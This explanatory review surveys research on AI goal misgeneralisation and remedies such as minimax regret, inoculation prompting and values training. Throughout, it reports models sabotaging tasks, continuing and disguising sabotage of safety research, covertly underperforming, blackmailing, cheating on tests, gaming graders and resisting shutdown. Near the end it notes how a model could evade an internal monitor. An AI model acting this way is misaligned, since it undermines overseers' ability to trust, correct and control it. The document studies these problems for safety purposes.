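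*Gram* (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to sabotage something. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs. The researchers attributed many of these cases to "overeagerness", in the form of excessive role-playing and trying too hard to complete the task. Overeagerness explains these cases without a hidden goal, but an overeager agent can still do damage, and training may have rewarded its eagerness.

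In October 2026, Dragan and Popa reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. In rare cases during training, it did try to game its own grading. The lack of sabotage is evidence against a strong, general drive to escape oversight, but it also means the tests can't show whether role-play or misunderstanding contributes to such behaviour in this model. Argon might also have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, cheated far less when peralice told it that it was being tested. Argon's attempts to game its grading fit a goal of high scores better than a goal of survival, since they would have raised its grade.

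The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests whether models undermine research on AI safety. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside a leading AI company. In later tests, UK AISI had models take over work in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview often tried to disguise what it was doing.

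A model that continues sabotage may be pursuing the result, or it may be staying consistent with the character that its earlier steps imply. The persona explanation predicts consistency, because a history of sabotage is strong evidence that the assistant in the conversation is a saboteur. Both explanations fit a model that hides its sabotage, since a saboteur in a story would hide it too. Starting the same task with no sabotage in the history would show how much the earlier steps contributed.

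More recently, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that OpenAI's model quietly does worse work on safety research. This case is harder to explain as an effort to do the job, because deliberate underperformance can't be a means to the assigned task. Mowshowitz fears that a misaligned model could underperform to ensure that its successors are misaligned too, but remarks that it had seemed odd to expect a model to care about that. A dislike of certain topics, or a habit from training that researchers haven't identified, could produce the same pattern.

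### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations better by changing one incentive at a time than by adding more dramatic scenarios. To test for a goal of survival, they could tell an agent that another agent will take over its unfinished work. Shutdown would then not prevent the work from being finished, so an agent that still resisted would need another reason. To test for a goal of acquiring resources, they could let an agent take spare credits that it doesn't need for its task but could clearly use for other things.

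Testing for role-play requires the reverse approach, which is to change the story and keep the incentives the same. For example, an agent could face the same choice in a message about a doomed AI and in a routine maintenance notice. Researchers could also look inside the network for the persona features that Vetter and colleagues identified. If these became active whenever an agent broke a rule, that would suggest role-play. To check for misunderstanding, researchers could ask a second copy of the model what the rules allow. If the second copy answers correctly and the first still breaks the rules, misunderstanding is unlikely.

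A learned goal should appear across unrelated tasks when no prompt supplies it, and it should persist when the instructions are clear and the setting is ordinary. Researchers would still need to identify the goal, and the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help. They would give one copy of a model documents saying that graders reward agents for accepting shutdown, and give another copy documents saying that graders reward finishing the task by any means. If the model's goal is to get high scores, the first copy should accept shutdown far more readily than the second. If its goal is to survive, the two copies should differ less, unless the model complies to stop its developers from retraining it.

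Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Running the same shutdown and resource tests on versions saved throughout training would show when the behaviour appears. If it increased after training on a particular kind of reward, but not in a matched run without that reward, researchers would have good evidence that the model learned it from that training.

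## Ways to bring the learned goal closer to the intended one

Shah and colleagues point out that developers who catch a system misgeneralising still have to work out how to retrain it. They also advise getting the training signal right first, because a system that generalises perfectly from a flawed signal will still do the wrong thing. Some remedies address only the flawed signal or only the misgeneralisation, and a few can make the other problem worse.

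### More varied training

When a wrong goal happens to fit the training, developers can help correct it by adding situations where pursuing it does not earn the reward. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels was enough to make agents much more likely to pursue the coin. Adding situations does not fix a flawed reward signal, because they help only if the reward is right in them.

Developers also have to know what to vary. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that it is difficult to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity, and Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 is an example. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, which had worked while people mostly used models for chat. But this chat training never included tools, and some Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail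 in tests that gave them control of an email account.

The researchers later took the same chat environments, left the users' requests unchanged, and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved somewhat faster on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. Added variety can therefore help even when it doesn't closely match the situations that matter. However, Anthropic knew to add tools only because the earlier model had failed.

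### Minimax regret

A training method can also search for revealing situations itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this using regret, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible score in a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks the worst mix of levels, $\Lambda$, for it:

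$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in only one maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses only 0.001 on average, so ordinary training does little to change its behavior. But its regret is 0 in 999 of the mazes and 1 in the other, so the adversary keeps choosing that one until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. The mouse's regret there then falls, and the adversary moves on to whichever maze now has the highest regret.

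Regret is a better criterion for choosing mazes than low scores. An adversary that looked for low scores could choose mazes where walls block off the cheese, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Regret in those mazes is zero, because no policy could do better.

In the simplest case, where the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level and has no regret. If training against the adversary gets within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal, it guarantees, as ordinary training does not, that the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ for any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the mix the agent meets after training.

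Real adversaries search less thoroughly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a simple one, which stores high-regret levels that turn up by chance and replays them, and a more advanced one, which also makes small edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1 per cent of levels distinguished the two goals, whereas ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. The best version, which edited levels and calculated the highest possible score exactly, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. If no levels did, the method could succeed only if its edits created some.

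Developers can rarely calculate the highest possible score. The practical version estimated it as the best score the agent had ever achieved in a level, which is too low if the agent has never played that level well. This was a particular problem in Keys and Chests, where an agent was unlikely to get a high score by chance in levels with few chests. Training with the adversary that made edits and estimated regret did worse there than ordinary training.

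*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can also stall when the adversary keeps choosing levels where no policy can reduce the regret further, for instance because the agent has to guess something it can't see. The adversary then ignores other levels where the agent could still improve. The paper's modified algorithm kept learning in these cases.

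Minimax regret addresses misgeneralised goals, but it relies on the reward signal being correct in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such cases. Suppose a bug in one level gives a huge reward for a worthless trick. The best possible score then includes that reward, so the agent's regret stays high until it learns the trick. The adversary would keep selecting that level, and the method would teach the agent to hack the reward.

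### Asking when candidate goals disagree

Both of these methods are meant to make training settle on the right goal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* mentions the alternative of building agents that remain uncertain between several possible goals, from 2016 work by Hadfield-Menell and others. After training in mazes with red doors, such an agent would treat both "reach a door" and "reach something red" as possible goals. If it then came across a blue door and a red object, the two goals would require different actions, and it could ask a person which to pursue.

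Whether to ask depends on what the answer costs. Suppose the agent gives its most likely goal a probability $p$, that acting on the right goal is worth 1 and on a wrong one 0, and that asking always reveals the right goal but costs $c$. Acting is worth $p$ on average and asking is worth $1-c$, so the agent should ask whenever

$$c < 1 - p$$

An agent that is 70 per cent sure should ask if the question costs less than 0.3.

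This approach can make an agent too cautious. The more alternative goals it considers, the more often at least one will imply a different action from its main goal. Suppose it considers 20 alternatives, and each independently implies a different action in 5 per cent of new situations. If the agent stopped at every disagreement, it would stop in 64 per cent of new situations. It could save time by ignoring unlikely goals, but it would need a good idea of which goals are unlikely, and it might ignore the intended goal.

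Having the agent defer to people can help with both gaps, because people can answer based on what they actually want rather than on the training signal. But this helps only when the goals the agent is considering conflict. If they are all wrong in the same way, the agent has no reason to ask.

In the closest experiment, by Trinh and colleagues, a CoinRun agent could get its next action from an expert. The agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take or when an anomaly detector flagged the situation as unusual, without considering several goals. Every version did better than an agent without help, but asking at random moments worked about as well as using the anomaly detector and clearly better than relying on the agent's uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought in the expert earlier, before the agent had passed the coin.

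Helper policies trained on the test levels did far better than random requests, so timing matters, but developers wouldn't normally have those levels to train on. The experiment also recorded the share of steps on which the agent asked for help but didn't penalize it for asking, so it doesn't show how much help is worth requesting. The results suggest that developers can't simply add deference to an agent that has already learned one goal, because that agent may be quite confident as it jumps over the coin.

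### Feedback from a language model

People are slow and expensive to ask, so researchers have also tried using a language model as the supervisor. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) describe an early test in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained a simulated mouse in mazes with the cheese in or near the upper right corner. Two thirds of the way through training, they gave GPT-4 examples of the mouse's runs and asked how its goal might fail to generalise. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4 identified the problem, which was that the cheese was always in or near that corner.

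The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of runs. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's choices and used it for the rest of the mouse's training, which still took place in the original mazes. They repeated this for ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in those mazes. The mouse found misplaced cheese more often for seven of the sizes and did about as well as before for the other three.

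The method had no effect when the cheese was always in the same corner square, because rewarding the mouse for finding cheese was then the same as rewarding it for reaching the corner, no matter how good the judge was. It helped most when the cheese could appear in a region of size 4, where the two goals differed often enough for feedback to have an effect.

GPT-4 correctly judged whether a run had reached the cheese 77 per cent of the time, though it could solve only 10 per cent of the mazes itself. This is modest evidence that a model can supervise a task it can't do, since guessing would have been right half the time. Current models would presumably judge such runs much better. The method addresses a misgeneralised goal by adding a second training signal, which has its own flaws. For example, GPT-4 tended to prefer whichever run came second, so the researchers had to show it each pair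 in both orders. A developer who had a correct reward for the new mazes could train the mouse on them directly instead.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Developers can also change what a language model learns from flawed training examples. In inoculation prompting, which two teams described in October 2025, developers add to the training data an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model.

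*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the trained model answered in English, often in capitals. When they added an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without the capitals.

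The likely explanation is that training changes a model less when the model already gives the answer a high probability. The loss for an answer with probability $p$ is $-\ln p$. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.001 to 0.9, the loss falls from 6.9 to 0.1, which leaves little for training to correct. Training still has to change the model to produce the capitals, because nothing in the prompt makes them more likely. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a different model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, but a similar prompt for a character who used capitals had a weaker effect.

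In the same way, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated emergent misalignment for three datasets, including the one with insecure code. A similar-looking prompt that didn't describe the bad behaviour had no such effect. The models still wrote insecure code, so in this case the method only limited how far the bad behaviour spread.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested whether the method could also stop the narrow behaviour. They trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by writing in the expected test result. After training with two of the four prompts that asked for cheating, the model solved more problems correctly than before. It had apparently learned to write Python and follow instructions without learning to cheat.

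That experiment had a flawed signal, but two others by Wichers and colleagues were closer to goal misgeneralisation. In one, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which the reviews that mentioned ambience were always the positive ones. In the other, users always proposed correct solutions to mathematics problems, so the model learned to agree with them. The training answers were right in both, and inoculation still reduced the unwanted behaviour. The method can therefore help with both gaps if developers can describe the behaviour they want to prevent.

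The prompt's wording matters a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the habit of agreeing, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. Developers can use this to choose a prompt, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often fail to bring out harmful behaviour at all, perhaps because the models refuse. Telling the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

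A bigger concern is that the behaviour may remain in the model and reappear under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model did not. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt. When they used the same prompt afterwards, 21.6 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them.

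The second figure is more relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model also trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training and found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. The evidence supports using inoculation prompting when a signal is known to be flawed and hard to fix, but not treating the resulting model as if it had never trained on the bad examples.

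### Training on reasons and good behaviour

Besides limiting the damage from bad examples, as inoculation does, developers can try to make good examples more effective. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 models had misbehaved in the blackmail tests mostly because of gaps in safety training, and that the models had fallen back on what they learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

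Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down temptations like those in the tests, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instruction before training. A third dataset contained no temptations for the AI. In it, users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, and the assistant's answers followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave.

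| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misalignment in three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Turning down similar temptations | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same, with reasons and nearly three times the data | About 1% |
| Advice to users, with a small dataset | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The advice dataset was only about 1/28 the size of the largest one, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. The broader result is better evidence of a real change than the low scores on the three tests, because training on near-copies of a test can improve behaviour on that test alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from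 the test.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only showing the behaviour. The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent supports this fairly directly. The final rewrite is harder to interpret because it may have improved the advice as well as the reasoning behind it.

These methods mainly address misgeneralisation. They help a model apply good values in situations that its safety training didn't cover, but they don't correct the rewards in the rest of its training. The researchers say explicitly that they wouldn't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage it.

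OpenAI has tested a similar idea with reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, wrote out 15 desirable traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. They used a language model to generate difficult conversations that called for these traits, each with its own marking criteria. These conversations made up 5 per cent of one model's training. Another model was trained with the same amount of computing power on standard tasks alone.

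The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on three. To rule out overlap between the training and the tests, the researchers trained another model whose 5 per cent consisted only of conversations about health. It did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40 per cent, though it still cheated often.

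The approach could help with both gaps, because it replaces some of the standard signal with one closer to what developers want, and the good behaviour seems to spread. But the other 95 per cent of the training stays the same, including any rewards for cheating. The new marking criteria are also a proxy. OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to follow its grader's preferences during reinforcement learning, and a model like that might learn that graders also like honesty and caution. It would then do well on many of the same evaluations without valuing either. A habit of pleasing graders wouldn't obviously explain why the models trained with this approach also resisted harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning better than the comparison models, but Jagadeesh and colleagues say further work is needed to isolate the cause.

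### Checking goals from the inside

A model may behave better in tests because its goal has improved or because it has learned to do well in tests. Researchers might be able to distinguish the two by reading the network's internal activity. They have already changed the behaviour of maze agents and misaligned language models by altering that activity. A reliable way to read a model's goal would reveal a wrong goal whether it came from a flawed training signal or from misgeneralisation, but developers would still have to correct the cause.

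Such tools are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and it uses interpretability to investigate incidents. But Lindsey thinks these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary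 line of defence.

Even a reliable monitor could stop working if developers trained a model to satisfy it. Google's accidental penalty made a model's written reasoning less useful in this way. If developers penalised a model for what a monitor detects inside it, the model could score well by changing how it represents a bad goal while keeping the goal. Developers who want an independent check therefore have to keep the monitor's results out of the reward and use them instead to decide which examples, environments or instructions to change.
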